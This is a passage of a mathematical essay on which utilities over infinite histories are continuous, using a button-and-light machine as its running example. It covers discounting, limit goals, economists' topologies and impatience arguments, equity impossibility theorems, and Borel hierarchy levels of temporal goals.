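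Main and Randour prove a closely related fact about costs. If every step costs at least some fixed positive amount, the total cost until an agent reaches its target is continuous, taking the cost to be infinite if the agent never reaches it. (Continuity at an infinite cost means that, for any given number, a long enough prefix guarantees a cost above that number.) If each step costs 1, the total cost up to and including the button press is $t$, and the utility above is the reciprocal of this cost. If steps cost nothing, continuity fails, because reaching the target costs nothing however late it happens, while never reaching it still has infinite cost.

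To be continuous, the utility must also fall towards 0 as the first press comes later. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, the utility is $1 - 1/t$ for a first press at step $t$ and 0 for never pressing. This utility is discontinuous because a very late first press is worth almost 1 while never pressing is worth 0. The earlier score of $1 - 2^{-r}$ for a first green light at step $r$ is discontinuous for the same reason.

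The utility $1/t$ fits the wider scheme of summable weights. The utility starts at 1 and is reduced by $1/(t(t+1))$ at each step $t$ if the agent has not yet pressed the button. For a first press at step $T$, the reductions add up to $1 - 1/T$, which leaves $1/T$, and if the agent never presses, they add up to 1, which leaves 0.

Something similar works for every continuous utility $u$. For each $k = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ choose a finite-horizon utility $v_k$ within $2^{-k}$ of $u$ on every history, with horizons $n_0 < n_1 < n_2 < \dots$. Then

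$$u = v_0 + (v_1 - v_0) + (v_2 - v_1) + \dots$$

The first $n_k$ steps determine the difference $v_k - v_{k-1}$, whose size is at most $2^{-k} + 2^{-(k-1)} = 3 \cdot 2^{-k}$. We can therefore treat the difference as a reward between −1 and 1 that arrives at step $n_k$ with weight $3 \cdot 2^{-k}$, and $v_0$ as a bounded reward at step $n_0$. The weights have a finite sum, so every continuous utility is a discounted sum if we can choose the weights to suit the utility and let the rewards depend on the whole past.

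### Horizon and cost

For the machine with the button and the light, a program can approximate the discounted sum by keeping two numbers, the total so far and the weight of the next step. At each step it adds the weight to the total if the light is green, then multiplies the weight by 0.9. After 66 steps the total is within 0.01 of the discounted sum over the whole infinite history. The program doesn't need a table that scores every prefix of 66 steps, which would have $4^{66}$ entries, about $5 \times 10^{39}$, too many for any computer to store.

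Yang and colleagues use both methods in one paper. To show that a certain kind of discounted objective is computable, they give a short program that calculates the horizon from the desired accuracy, reads that many steps and keeps a running sum. The rewards come from a small finite-state machine, so the program also tracks the machine's state. Their general theorem about learning also has to cover objectives without this structure, so its proof turns each prefix up to the horizon into a separate state of a new, much larger decision problem. This establishes that a finite number of samples is enough, but it would be very wasteful for the discounted count.

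The horizon therefore measures how much of a history one has to read, which doesn't determine how much computation is needed to score it. At γ = 0.999 the horizon is 11,508 steps and the number of prefixes has 6,929 digits, yet the running sum takes one multiplication and at most one addition per step. A utility that gave each of the $4^{66}$ prefixes its own unrelated score would have a horizon of at most 66 steps, but computing it would require the whole table of scores. Choosing actions can also take far more computation than scoring a history, because an agent that plans ahead has to compare many possible futures.

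### The discount factor as a chance of continuing

Suppose that after every step the machine breaks down for good with probability $1-\gamma$, whatever the agent has done. Step $t$ then takes place with probability $\gamma^{t-1}$. If every green light before the breakdown counts for 1, the expected count is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} g_t,$$

with $g_t$ as before, for the light that the machine would show if it were still running. A late green light is worth as much as an early one, provided that the machine is still running to show it. The expected number of steps is $1/(1-\gamma)$. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of γ = 0.95 with steps of a tenth of a second, which corresponds to a lifetime of about 2 seconds.

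One can also make the breakdown part of the environment, have the light stay red forever afterward, and use the number of green lights as the utility. Every policy then has the same expected value as before. But this utility is not a continuous function of the history, because after any prefix the rest of the history may contain no green lights or infinitely many. So the same preferences among policies can come from a continuous utility in one description of the problem and a discontinuous one in another.

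The equivalence requires the risk of termination to be constant and outside the agent's control. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) warns that a fixed γ may be inaccurate if the chance of termination depends on states or actions. If pressing the button wears the machine out, for example, a fixed γ doesn't reflect that pressing makes termination more likely. A discount factor that varies with the history, as in Main and Randour's theorem, can represent this, and the sum stays continuous as long as the chance of surviving each step stays below some fixed number less than 1.

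Uncertainty about a constant risk changes the weights too. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) derives the chance of surviving to time $t$ for an agent whose beliefs about the breakdown rate follow a gamma distribution, a common family of distributions over positive numbers. With shape α and rate β, the chance is

$$\frac{1}{(t/\beta + 1)^{\alpha}},$$

which shrinks like a power of $t$ and not geometrically. With β = 1 and α = 2 the survival weights are $1/(t+1)^2$, and the horizon is again about $1/\varepsilon$. With α = 1 they are $1/(t+1)$, whose sum diverges. The agent is then certain that the machine will break down some day, but its expected lifetime is infinite, because it gives too much probability to very low breakdown rates. Expected total reward can be infinite as well, so the survival reading doesn't always produce a usable utility.

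### Whether discounting misstates the goal

With γ = 0.99, a light that is green for 69 steps and then red forever scores slightly higher than one that is red for 69 steps and then green forever (0.5002 against 0.4998, on a scale from 0 to 1). Hardly any engineer who asks for a green light would rank them this way. In economics, a discount factor can express real impatience, but a server's operator doesn't value its first hour more than its thousandth. If the designer cares about all steps equally, a capable agent that maximizes the discounted sum will pursue the wrong goal.

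Discounting can also distort a task that the agent either completes or fails. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines episodes with a single reward for success. If all episodes have the same length and the reward comes at the end, discounting multiplies every policy's value by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. If an episode stops as soon as the agent succeeds, earlier success has a higher value. With γ = 0.99, an 80 per cent chance of success at step 10 then beats a 90 per cent chance at step 50. The paper bounds the distortion by ξ for episodes of at most $H$ steps if $\gamma \ge (1-\xi)^{1/H}$. For 50 steps and a distortion of at most 0.01, γ has to be at least about 0.9998. Because the bound depends on $H$, it cannot be used to choose γ for a task without a time limit.

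A defender of discounting can reply that the discount factor is a modelling device and doesn't require anyone to believe that later steps matter less. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024), a control engineering paper, takes roughly this view. It rejects the common explanation that discounting just keeps an infinite sum finite, because that doesn't help an engineer choose γ, and it treats geometric discounting as a coarse model of a process with a limited lifetime. Its example is a process that takes one step per hour and has a 70 per cent chance of lasting 20 years, which gives a γ of about 0.999998. A γ of 0.99 per hour would mean an expected lifetime of about four days.

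The reply is convincing when γ comes from an estimate of how long the process will last. It is much weaker when someone picks 0.99 because a short horizon is convenient, since the agent will then neglect most of the machine's working life. However, a γ based on such an estimate can make the horizon very long. For the 20-year process, the scaled sum has a horizon of about 2.3 million steps, or 258 years, for an error of 0.01.

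Other weights do not remove the difficulty. Hutter notes that any fixed horizon is too short for some task; looking five moves ahead, for example, is enough for tic-tac-toe but far too little for chess. His own weights, $1/(t(t+1))$, make an agent more farsighted as it ages, but at the start they put half of the total weight on the first step. For any weights with a finite sum, the first $N$ steps carry at least 99 per cent of the total for some $N$, so a light that is green for $N$ steps and red from then on scores at least 99 per cent as much as one that stays green forever.

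## Goals about the limit: eventually, always and the long-run average

Discounting makes a utility continuous by putting almost all the weight on some finite beginning of the history. The other five ways of scoring the light do not, and all five are discontinuous. To prove this for each one, it is enough to find, for every $n$, two histories that agree for the first $n$ steps but have utilities 1 and 0, because then no common horizon exists for any error below 1.

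The same two continuations work for all five goals. After the first $n$ shared steps, let the light be green for ever in one history and red for ever in the other, with the same actions in both. Only the choice of the first $n$ lights depends on the goal. They must all be red for "green at some time", because one green light would already secure the goal, and all green for "green always". For "infinitely often", "eventually always" and the long-run average, they can be any colours.

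Suppose the light is green with probability 1/2 at each step. An observer knows that "green at some time" holds as soon as they see a green light, and the chance of seeing none in the first twenty steps is less than one in a million. But no finite number of steps is enough to tell whether the light is green infinitely often.

### What an observer can confirm or refute

Boker and colleagues describe this situation with a "ghost monitor", an imaginary device that watches a history and keeps a list of the utilities that are still possible. For a yes-or-no goal, the list normally starts with both 0 and 1. The observer can confirm the goal if 0 drops out and refute it if 1 drops out.

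| Goal | Can a prefix confirm it? | Can a prefix refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Green for the first two steps | Whenever it holds | Whenever it fails |
| Green at some time | Whenever it holds | Never |
| Green always | Never | Whenever it fails |
| Green infinitely often | Never | Never |
| Eventually always green | Never | Never |
| Long-run average at least 1/2 | Never | Never |

The control exercises from Yang and colleagues illustrate three of these rows. The underpowered car confirms its goal if it reaches the hilltop once, but a thousand failed attempts don't show that it never will. With the pole on the cart, one fall refutes the goal, and no amount of balancing confirms it. With the pendulum, neither a fall nor a long spell upright is conclusive, because the controller may still swing it up for good after a fall, and it may still fall after a long spell upright.

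"Infinitely often" has the same entries as "eventually always" because the light is green infinitely often exactly when it is not eventually always red. A prefix that confirmed either goal for green would refute the other goal for red.

For some goals, a finite prefix can reveal some violations but not others. Suppose a server should grant every request before the next one arrives. This combines two goals that Boker and colleagues discuss separately, "no second request before a grant" and "every request eventually gets a grant". An observer can refute the first as soon as a second request arrives before the grant. If the server stops granting and no second request ever comes, it violates only the second goal, and no prefix can establish that because the grant may still come.

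A system can also grant every request eventually while the average wait grows without limit. If the first request waits 1 tick, the second 2, the third 3 and so on, every request is granted, but the average wait over the first $k$ requests is $(k+1)/2$.

### Goals with a fixed deadline

"Green for the first two steps" is the only goal in the table that an observer can confirm whenever it holds and refute whenever it fails. Yang and colleagues note that the goals with this property are exactly the *finitary* ones, meaning those for which one finite horizon is long enough to decide whether the goal holds in any history.

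By the earlier theorem on common horizons, finitary goals are also the only continuous yes-or-no goals. Main and Randour add that these goals are exactly the finite unions of cylinder sets. The machine with the button and the light has 16 prefixes of length two. The light is green at both steps in four of them, one for each pair of actions, so "green for the first two steps" is the union of the four corresponding cylinder sets.

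Adding a deadline turns "green at some time" into a finitary goal, such as "green within the first million steps". On any one history the two goals agree if the deadline is late enough, but no deadline is late enough for all histories. If the first green light comes one step after the deadline, the history has utility 1 under the original goal but 0 under the finitary one.

### Goals that ignore every finite beginning

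A utility is *prefix-independent* if changing any finite number of steps in a history does not affect the utility. "Infinitely often", "eventually always" and the long-run average all have this property. For the average, changing $n$ steps alters the running average after $N$ steps by at most $n/N$, which goes to 0 as $N$ grows. "Some time" and "always" are not prefix-independent, because changing a single light can change their value.

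If a utility is both continuous and prefix-independent, it is constant. To prove this, take any two histories $h$ and $h'$ and splice them together:

$$k_n = h_{1:n}\,h'_{n+1:\infty}.$$

The history $k_n$ has the first $n$ steps of $h$ and the later steps of $h'$. It differs from $h'$ in at most $n$ steps, so $u(k_n) = u(h')$ for every $n$. It also shares its first $n$ steps with $h$, so by continuity $u(k_n)$ converges to $u(h)$ as $n$ grows. Since $u(k_n)$ is constant, $u(h') = u(h)$.

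The proof uses continuity only at $h$, so a prefix-independent utility that takes two different values is discontinuous at every history. "Eventually always green" and the long-run average both have utility 1 if the light is always green and 0 if it is always red, so both are discontinuous everywhere.

Main and Randour and Kozachinskiy (2020), in *Continuous Positional Payoffs*, define prefix-independence slightly differently. They require the utility to stay the same if one deletes any finite beginning and counts the next step as step 1. This stronger condition implies the definition above, because two histories that differ in finitely many steps become identical after a long enough deletion. The goal "green at infinitely many even-numbered steps" satisfies the definition above but not theirs, because deleting one step turns the even-numbered steps into odd-numbered ones. The theorem holds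 under both definitions.

Kozachinskiy studies two-player games on finite graphs in which one player tries to maximise a utility of the infinite path and the other tries to minimise it. When the utility is a discounted sum or a long-run average, both players can play optimally by looking only at the current position. The long-run average isn't continuous, so simple optimal play doesn't require continuity, and limit goals can be practical to pursue in known environments.

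For continuous utilities, Kozachinskiy proves that such memoryless play suffices in every game of this kind exactly when the past never reverses the ranking of two futures. Discounted sums satisfy this condition, because the past adds a fixed amount and scales down what follows, and neither affects which future is better. A continuous utility can therefore rank futures the same way whatever the past, but its value must depend on the past unless it is constant.

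The splicing proof assumes that every spliced sequence is a possible history. That is true if all sequences of actions and observations count as histories, but a particular environment may make some impossible. Main and Randour consider environments with finitely many states and include only the histories that can occur. If the agent can reach every state from every other, a continuous prefix-independent utility must again be constant, but otherwise it need not be.

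Suppose the agent starts in a hallway with two doors, which lock behind it. One leads to a room where the light is always green, and the other to a room where it is always red. If the agent must choose a door at the first step, "eventually always green" is continuous on the possible histories, because that step determines the outcome. If the agent may stay in the hallway as long as it likes, the goal is discontinuous again. The history in which it stays there for ever has a single utility, but after any prefix of that history the agent can still enter either room.

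### The best guess at a long-run average

If a utility is prefix-independent, a prefix doesn't narrow the range of possible values at all. The supremum $M(s)$ and infimum $m(s)$ are the same for every prefix $s$, so the best worst-case error is half the full range. For a long-run average between 0 and 1, this gives

$$E_n = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) = \tfrac{1}{2} \quad\text{for every } n.$$

The constant guess 1/2 achieves this bound without using the history, and no other finite-horizon estimate achieves it. After any prefix, the light may stay green forever, which makes the average 1, or red forever, which makes it 0. Any estimate other than 1/2 is therefore off by more than 1/2 in one of these cases.

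The running average is a worse estimate by this standard. After a million green lights it is 1, and if the light is red from then on, the long-run average is 0. So the running average has a worst-case error of 1 at every horizon, twice that of the constant guess. (Few engineers would discard a million observations and answer 1/2. If they know something about the machine, they are right not to.)

### Running averages that never converge

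In the doubling blocks from the start (green for 1 step, red for 2, green for 4 and so on), the running average never converges. At the end of each run, the counts are:

| Steps so far | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 | 63 | 127 | 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green steps so far | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 21 | 21 | 85 | 85 |
| Running average | 1.000 | 0.333 | 0.714 | 0.333 | 0.677 | 0.333 | 0.669 | 0.333 |

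After $m$ green runs there have been $1 + 4 + \dots + 4^{m-1} = (4^m-1)/3$ green steps. The red run that follows brings the total to $4^m - 1$ steps, so the running average at that point is exactly 1/3. At the end of the $m$-th green run, the total is only $4^m/2 - 1$ steps, and the running average is

$$\frac{(4^m-1)/3}{4^m/2-1},$$

which approaches 2/3 from above as $m$ grows. The running average rises during green runs and falls during red ones, so it keeps swinging between these two levels.

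The runs have to grow quickly for this to happen. If their lengths are 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, each new run is a vanishing share of the total, and the running average converges to 1/2. If each run is $r$ times as long as the one before, the average swings between about $1/(r+1)$ and $r/(r+1)$, or about 1/11 and 10/11 when $r = 10$.

Scoring such a history requires choosing between the liminf and the limsup of its running average. The liminf is the highest level that the average eventually stays above, allowing for an arbitrarily small margin. The limsup is the highest level that it reaches infinitely often, with the same allowance. For the doubling blocks, the liminf is 1/3 and the limsup is 2/3. The liminf corresponds to "eventually always" and the limsup to "infinitely often", applied to the running average instead of the light.

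In this history the running average of red lights also swings between 1/3 and 2/3. The liminf scores for green and red therefore add up to 2/3, and the limsup scores to 4/3, even though every light is either green or red. Scaled discounted counts of green and red, by contrast, always add up to 1. The choice between liminf and limsup doesn't affect the error bound, because both versions are prefix-independent and range from 0 to 1.

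### Histories on which the average converges

A defender of running averages may reply that the doubling blocks are contrived and that running averages do converge on ordinary histories. In the earlier environment, where pressing gives green with probability 3/4, the running average of an agent that always presses converges to 3/4 with probability 1, by the law of large numbers. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the average is off by more than $\delta$ after $n$ steps is at most $2e^{-2n\delta^2}$, or about 0.0007 for 10,000 steps and $\delta = 0.02$.

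The proof of the 1/2 bound uses one history that ends in unbroken green and another that ends in unbroken red, not the doubling blocks. The running average converges on both histories, so excluding every history without a limit would leave the bound at 1/2. Convergence means that for any allowed error there is a step after which the running average stays within that error of its limit. That step depends on the history, and a prefix isn't enough to tell whether it has passed.

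Hoeffding's inequality gives a useful bound here because the probability of green is assumed to stay at 3/4 for ever. A machine that behaves this way for 10,000 steps and then breaks down for good can produce the same lights up to that point, but its long-run average is 0. Similarly, if an observer knows that the light repeats a pattern of $p$ steps from the start, the first $p$ steps give the exact average. In both cases the information about the future comes from the assumption, not from the prefix.

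Without such assumptions, no rule for estimating the long-run average can converge to the right value on every history. Suppose that some rule did, and consider a history in which the light stays green until the rule's estimate exceeds 2/3, then red until the estimate falls below 1/3, then green again, and so on. Each switch must happen eventually, because if the light stayed green for ever the average would be 1, and if it stayed red for ever the average would be 0. The estimates therefore never converge on this history, which contradicts the assumption. The same construction rules out such a rule for "infinitely often" and "eventually always". For "green at some time", a rule that answers 0 until the first green light and 1 from then on converges to the right value on every history.

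## Whether another notion of closeness would change the verdict

So far, two histories have counted as close if they share a long prefix. A function can be continuous under one distance and discontinuous under another, so a defender of the long-run average can object that the discontinuity comes from the choice of distance, not from the goal. The objection has some support in economics, where researchers have argued since the 1960s about how to rank infinite streams of consumption and often measure closeness in a way that makes the long-run average continuous.

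### The supremum distance

Replace the light with a lamp whose brightness at step $t$ gives a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The *supremum distance* between two reward streams is the largest difference at any single step, or more exactly the supremum of the differences:

$$D(r,r') = \sup_t |r_t - r'_t|.$$

A lamp that always shines at 0.50 is at distance 0.02 from one that always shines at 0.52. Two lamps that match for a million steps are at distance 1 if one then goes dark while the other shines at full brightness.

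Suppose that $D(r,r') = \delta$, and let $A_n$ and $A'_n$ be the running averages of the two streams after $n$ steps. Then

$$|A_n - A'_n| \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} |r_t - r'_t| \;\le\; \delta.$$

So $A_n \le A'_n + \delta$ for every $n$, and taking the liminf of both sides gives $\liminf A_n \le \liminf A'_n + \delta$. The same holds with the two streams exchanged. The long-run averages differ by at most $\delta$, the largest per-step difference, so the long-run average is continuous in the supremum distance. The proof for the limsup is the same.

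This kind of continuity limits the effect of small measurement errors. If a gauge misreads the brightness by at most 0.02 at every step, the long-run average of its readings is within 0.02 of the true average. Andrade, Bastianello and Orrillo (2026), in *Future-blindness and the product topology*, describe continuity as a robustness assumption in this sense, because small perturbations of the streams should not reverse a ranking. The discounted sum is robust both to small errors at every step and to large changes after step one million, whereas the long-run average is robust only to the small errors.

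The supremum distance also makes very many utilities continuous. If every reward changes by at most $\delta$, the supremum, infimum, limsup and liminf of the stream also change by at most $\delta$, so all six ways of scoring the light are continuous. The original light gives only rewards of 0 or 1, so any two different streams are at distance 1. Since no other stream lies within 1/2 of a given one, every function of the lights is continuous, including the utility that is 1 if the number of green lights is finite and odd and 0 otherwise.

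### What a prefix can establish

An observer can use supremum continuity to estimate a stream's utility only if they know that the stream is close to one whose utility is known. They can never learn this from a prefix, because after any number of steps the lamp may stay at full brightness forever or go dark forever, and these two continuations are at distance 1, the largest possible. The best worst-case error for the long-run average is still 1/2, because it depends only on the highest and lowest utilities possible after a given prefix, and those do not depend on which streams we call close.

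No other topology helps a finite observer either. A topology specifies which sets are open, and a finite observer can use an open set only if every history in it has a prefix that guarantees membership. The sets with this property are exactly the open sets of the Cantor topology. If every open set of another topology has the property, then that topology makes no further utilities continuous. If some open set lacks it, that set contains a history whose membership no prefix guarantees, so a finite observer cannot use the set.

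### Topologies that embody impatience

Economists have studied the same question in terms of preferences. Brown and Lewis (1981), in *Myopic Economic Agents*, used topologies to define short-sightedness. An agent is *myopic* if, whenever it prefers a stream $x$ to a stream $y$, it still prefers $x$ when a third stream $z$ is added to $y$ from a late enough step onwards.

For example, let $x$ be a lamp that always shines at 0.6 and $y$ one that always shines at 0.5, and offer to raise $y$ to full brightness after step $n$. With γ = 0.9 and a discounted sum scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the improved $y$ is worth $0.5 + 0.5 \cdot 0.9^n$. This is less than 0.6 once $n$ is at least 16, so the agent declines any later improvement. An agent that maximises the long-run average accepts the offer for every $n$, since the improved stream has an average of 1 however late the improvement comes. Its preference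 is continuous in the supremum distance but not myopic. (*Hyperopic topologies on l∞* studies the opposite extreme, consumers who value only the long run.)

Brown and Lewis call a topology myopic if every preference that is continuous in it is myopic. Among locally convex topologies, a broad and well-behaved class, they proved that the largest myopic one is the Mackey topology, which economists had already used to prove that markets with infinitely many goods have equilibria. Two streams are close in this topology if

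$$\sup_t a_t\,|r_t - r'_t|$$

is small for suitable weights $a_t$ that shrink to zero. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this amounts to closeness on a prefix. For any ε, the weights fall below ε after some step $N$, so differences after step $N$ cannot push the supremum above ε. For bounded rewards, then, the topology that economists derived from myopia is the product topology, in which two streams are close if their first $N$ rewards are nearly equal for some large $N$.

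With unbounded rewards, the two topologies differ. Andrade and colleagues call an agent *eventually blind* if it declines late improvements even when they grow to compensate for the delay. They prove that the product topology is the largest locally convex topology in which every continuous preference is eventually blind. An ordinary discounter need not be eventually blind. If step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$, a reward of $2^n at every step after step $n$ is worth exactly 1 in total for every $n$, so no delay makes it negligible.

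These results show that continuity in the product topology is a substantive assumption about preferences. Andrade and colleagues quote the economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson, who wrote in 1980 that such an assumption "also reflects a value judgement".

### Moving a reward ever later

The value judgement conflicts with a common view of fairness between generations. Suppose each step stands for a generation and utility satisfies *equal treatment*, meaning that swapping what happens at any two steps never changes the utility. Suppose also that more is better, so a stream with one green light is worth more than a stream with none.

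No utility that is continuous in the product topology meets both requirements. Let $e_t$ be the stream that is green only at step $t$, and let $0$ be the stream that is always red. By equal treatment, $u(e_1) = u(e_t)$ for every $t$. But $e_t$ shares its first $t-1$ steps with the all-red stream, so by continuity $u(e_t)$ converges to $u(0)$ as $t$ grows. Hence

$$u(e_1) = u(0),$$

and the single green light is worth nothing.

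The argument also works for rankings without numbers. If $e_1$ is strictly better than the all-red stream, continuity implies that $e_1$ is strictly better than every stream close enough to all-red, such as $e_t$ for a large $t$. But equal treatment makes $e_1$ and $e_t$ equally good, which is a contradiction. Economists trace this kind of impossibility to Diamond's *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (1965), which examines both the product topology and the supremum distance.

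Even without the requirement that more is better, the remaining two force every stream to have the same utility. Take any stream of lights and turn every light after step $n$ red. The altered stream has at most $n$ green lights, and finitely many swaps can move all of them past any given step, so by the same reasoning it has the same utility as the all-red stream. As $n$ grows, the altered streams converge to the original, so by continuity the original has that utility too. Shinotsuka, in *Equity, continuity, and myopia*, similarly proves that the only preference that is continuous in the Mackey topology and satisfies equal treatment is the trivial one, which never ranks one stream above another.

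For streams of lights, this extends the earlier theorem that a continuous, prefix-independent utility is constant. Prefix-independent utilities treat dates equally, since swapping two dates changes only two steps. "Green at some time" and "green always" also treat dates equally, but they are not prefix-independent.

### The conflict without the product topology

In the supremum distance the proof fails at once, because $e_t$ stays at distance 1 from the all-red stream however large $t$ is. Impatience can still follow from other assumptions. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, measured closeness by the supremum distance and showed that a few simple postulates imply impatience for broad classes of consumption programmes. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* sets out five of them:

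- Continuity: a small enough change in the stream changes the utility only slightly.
- Sensitivity: some change in the first step alone changes the utility.
- Non-complementarity: the ranking of two first steps does not depend on what follows, and the ranking of two continuations does not depend on the first step.
- Stationarity: putting the same step in front of two streams does not change their ranking.
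- Boundedness: there is a best stream and a worst one.

If closeness means the supremum distance, the long-run average is continuous and satisfies all of Koopmans's postulates except sensitivity. The postulates exclude it only because no change to an individual step, or even to the first million steps, affects it.

HET Website sketches how sensitivity leads to impatience. Suppose stream A is better than stream B, and the same first step is added to the start of both. By stationarity A's version is still better, but if the shared step counts for something, the difference between the two should shrink. In a discounted sum the difference is multiplied by γ, whereas in the long-run average it stays the same. HET Website acknowledges that this part of the argument is purely intuitive, and to arrive at a discounted sum it must also assume that utility is a sum over the separate periods.

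In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that no utility can both treat all dates equally and rise whenever red lights turn green, whether one light changes or infinitely many. Their result doesn't assume continuity, so even allowing the utility to be discontinuous in every familiar topology would not help. It already applies to streams of zeros and ones.

Suppose such a utility $u$ exists. List the rational numbers between 0 and 1 as $q_1, q_2, q_3, \dots$. For each real number $x$ between 0 and 1, let $G_x$ be the stream that is green at step $t$ exactly when $q_t < x$, and let $G_x^+$ be the same stream with its first red light turned green. Since more is better, $u(G_x) < u(G_x^+)$, so an interval of numbers lies between the two values.

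Now take a real number $y$ greater than $x$. Infinitely many rationals lie between $x$ and $y$, so $G_y$ is green wherever $G_x$ is green and at infinitely many other steps. Swap the extra green light of $G_x^+$ into one of those other steps, unless it is already there. By equal treatment this does not change the utility. The resulting stream is green only where $G_y$ is, and it is red at infinitely many steps where $G_y$ is green. Therefore

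$$u(G_x) < u(G_x^+) < u(G_y) < u(G_y^+),$$

and the intervals for $x$ and $y$ do not overlap. Each interval contains a rational number, so every real number between 0 and 1 would have a rational number of its own. That is impossible, because the rationals are countable and the reals are not.

Every utility function on the light therefore has a drawback. The discounted count does not treat dates equally. The other five scores do, but each is unchanged by some additional green lights.

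A theorist may also give up numerical utilities and keep only a ranking of histories. Rankings that treat dates equally and respect "more is better" exist, but Jonsson and Voorneveld (2018) explain that they have no numerical representation and that no one can construct them explicitly, so an agent could hardly use one to maximise expected utility.

Koopmans later tried measuring each path against a fixed baseline. In a lecture printed in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, he values an extra unit of consumption equally in every future decade. In the example of the light, this means counting the green lights a history gains relative to the baseline, minus those it loses. The count treats all dates equally and is finite if the two histories differ at finitely many steps. But if a history alternately gains and loses a green light, the running count goes 1, 0, 1,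 0 forever without converging, so the rule does not score every history.

### Discount the future or give up continuity

Some economists take these results as a case for discounting. If every generation must count and the utility must be a number, dates cannot count equally, and the obvious remedy is to give later ones less weight. The long-run average, which does not discount, ranks a lamp that is dark for a million years and then shines at 0.501 for ever above one that shines at 0.500 throughout. HET Website makes the same point with a planner who starves one generation for tiny gains to all later ones. According to Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018), Kenneth Arrow accepted the logical force of Koopmans's argument, "perhaps rather reluctantly".

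The case for discounting supports unequal weights, but it doesn't single out a discount factor or show that the weights must shrink geometrically. Discounting also puts almost all the weight on some finite number of early generations, so a large enough gain to them can outweigh the ruin of all later generations.

Frank Ramsey held that discounting future enjoyments is ethically indefensible. Someone who agrees can reject continuity in the product topology as an ethical requirement, because in that topology a single reward in the distant future is almost the same as no reward, which a believer in equal treatment denies. Arguing for discounting from this kind of continuity is therefore close to assuming the conclusion. This objection does not work against Basu and Mitra, whose proof assumes no continuity. A believer in equal treatment still has to give up either a numerical utility or the principle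 that every improvement counts.

Even if an operator's values need not be continuous, continuity still limits what a finite observer can estimate. An operator who cares as much about the thousandth year as about the first can reasonably want a high long-run average. But the operator's monitor records only a finite prefix of the history, so without further assumptions about the machine, the worst-case error of the monitor's estimate is still 1/2.

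## How discontinuous a goal is: the Borel and Wadge hierarchies

All yes-or-no limit goals have the same worst-case error, even though a prefix can settle some of them and can never settle others. Descriptive set theory, which sorts sets of infinite sequences by complexity, has two scales for such differences. The Borel hierarchy ranks goals by how often "for some" and "for all" alternate in their definitions. The Wadge hierarchy is finer and compares two goals directly, based on whether a step-by-step translation of histories turns one into the other.

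### Building goals from cylinder sets

Identify each yes-or-no goal with the set of histories that meet it. The simplest goals are the finitary ones, the finite unions of cylinder sets. One of them is $S_t$, the set of histories with a green light at step $t$. "Green at some time" is the union of $S_1, S_2, S_3, \dots$, and "green always" is their intersection. In general, the countable unions of finitary goals (unions of a finite or infinite list) are exactly the open sets, and the countable intersections are exactly the closed sets. Repeating the two operations gives the Borel hierarchy:

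- $\Sigma_1$ contains the open sets and $\Pi_1$ the closed sets.
- $\Sigma_2$ contains the countable unions of closed sets and $\Pi_2$ the countable intersections of open sets.
- $\Sigma_3$ contains the countable unions of $\Pi_2$ sets and $\Pi_3$ the countable intersections of $\Sigma_2$ sets.

The construction continues through all finite levels and then through infinite ones, and produces the *Borel sets*. The complement of a $\Sigma_n$ set is a $\Pi_n$ set. ($\Sigma_2$, for example, is usually written $\Sigma^0_2$, but the superscript matters only for sets outside this hierarchy.) Each level includes all lower ones, and Airey, Jackson and Mance (2016) recall in *Some complexity results in the theory of normal numbers* that each also contains sets that appear at no lower level. The *Borel rank* of a goal is the number of the first level at which it appears.

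We can place a goal in the Borel hierarchy by writing out its definition. Each "for some" (∃) is a union and each "for all" (∀) is an intersection, and neighbouring quantifiers of the same kind merge into one. Let $A_n$ be the share of green lights in the first $n$ steps, and let $k$, $m$, $n$ and $t$ be positive whole numbers.

| Goal | Definition | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Green at some time | $\exists t:\ g_t = 1$ | $\Sigma_1$ |
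| Green always | $\forall t:\ g_t = 1$ | $\Pi_1$ |
| Eventually always green | $\exists m\,\forall t \ge m:\ g_t = 1$ | $\Sigma_2$ |
| Green infinitely often | $\forall m\,\exists t \ge m:\ g_t = 1$ | $\Pi_2$ |
| Limsup average at least $c$ | $\forall k\,\forall m\,\exists n \ge m:\ A_n \ge c - 1/k$ | $\Pi_2$ |
| Liminf average above $c$ | $\exists k\,\exists m\,\forall n \ge m:\ A_n \ge c + 1/k$ | $\Sigma_2$ |
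| Liminf average at least $c$ | $\forall k\,\exists m\,\forall n \ge m:\ A_n \ge c - 1/k$ | $\Pi_3$ |
| Limsup average above $c$ | $\exists k\,\forall m\,\exists n \ge m:\ A_n \ge c + 1/k$ | $\Sigma_3$ |

In *The Power of Counting Steps in Quantitative Games*, Bose, Ibsen-Jensen and colleagues (2024) write the two second-level averages in this form, with threshold 0 and arbitrary rational rewards.

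The choice between "at least" and "above" moves a goal by a whole level, though an operator who wants the light green 99 per cent of the time would hardly notice the difference. If the liminf average is above $c$, the running average stays above $c$ by some fixed margin from some step onwards. If the liminf average only has to be at least $c$, the running average may approach $c$ from below for ever, so each margin below $c$ needs its own starting step, which adds another quantifier.

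Chatterjee and colleagues study *isolated* thresholds, for which the difference disappears. A threshold is isolated if no history scores within some fixed distance of it. For example, if no history of a system has a liminf average between 0.4 and 0.6, then "at least 0.5" and "above 0.45" describe the same histories, and the goal drops to the second level.

### The classes of temporal properties

Verification researchers arrived at almost the same levels from the engineering side. Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli classified the goals that one can state in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language with operators such as F ("at some time") and G ("always"). "Eventually always green" is F G *green* in this language, and "green infinitely often" is G F *green*. The definitions in *A Simple Rewrite System for the Normalization of Linear Temporal Logic* (2023) start from a set $L$ of good prefixes,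 and Boker and colleagues match the basic classes to Borel levels:

| Class | The goal holds when | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | some prefix is in $L$ | $\Sigma_1$ |
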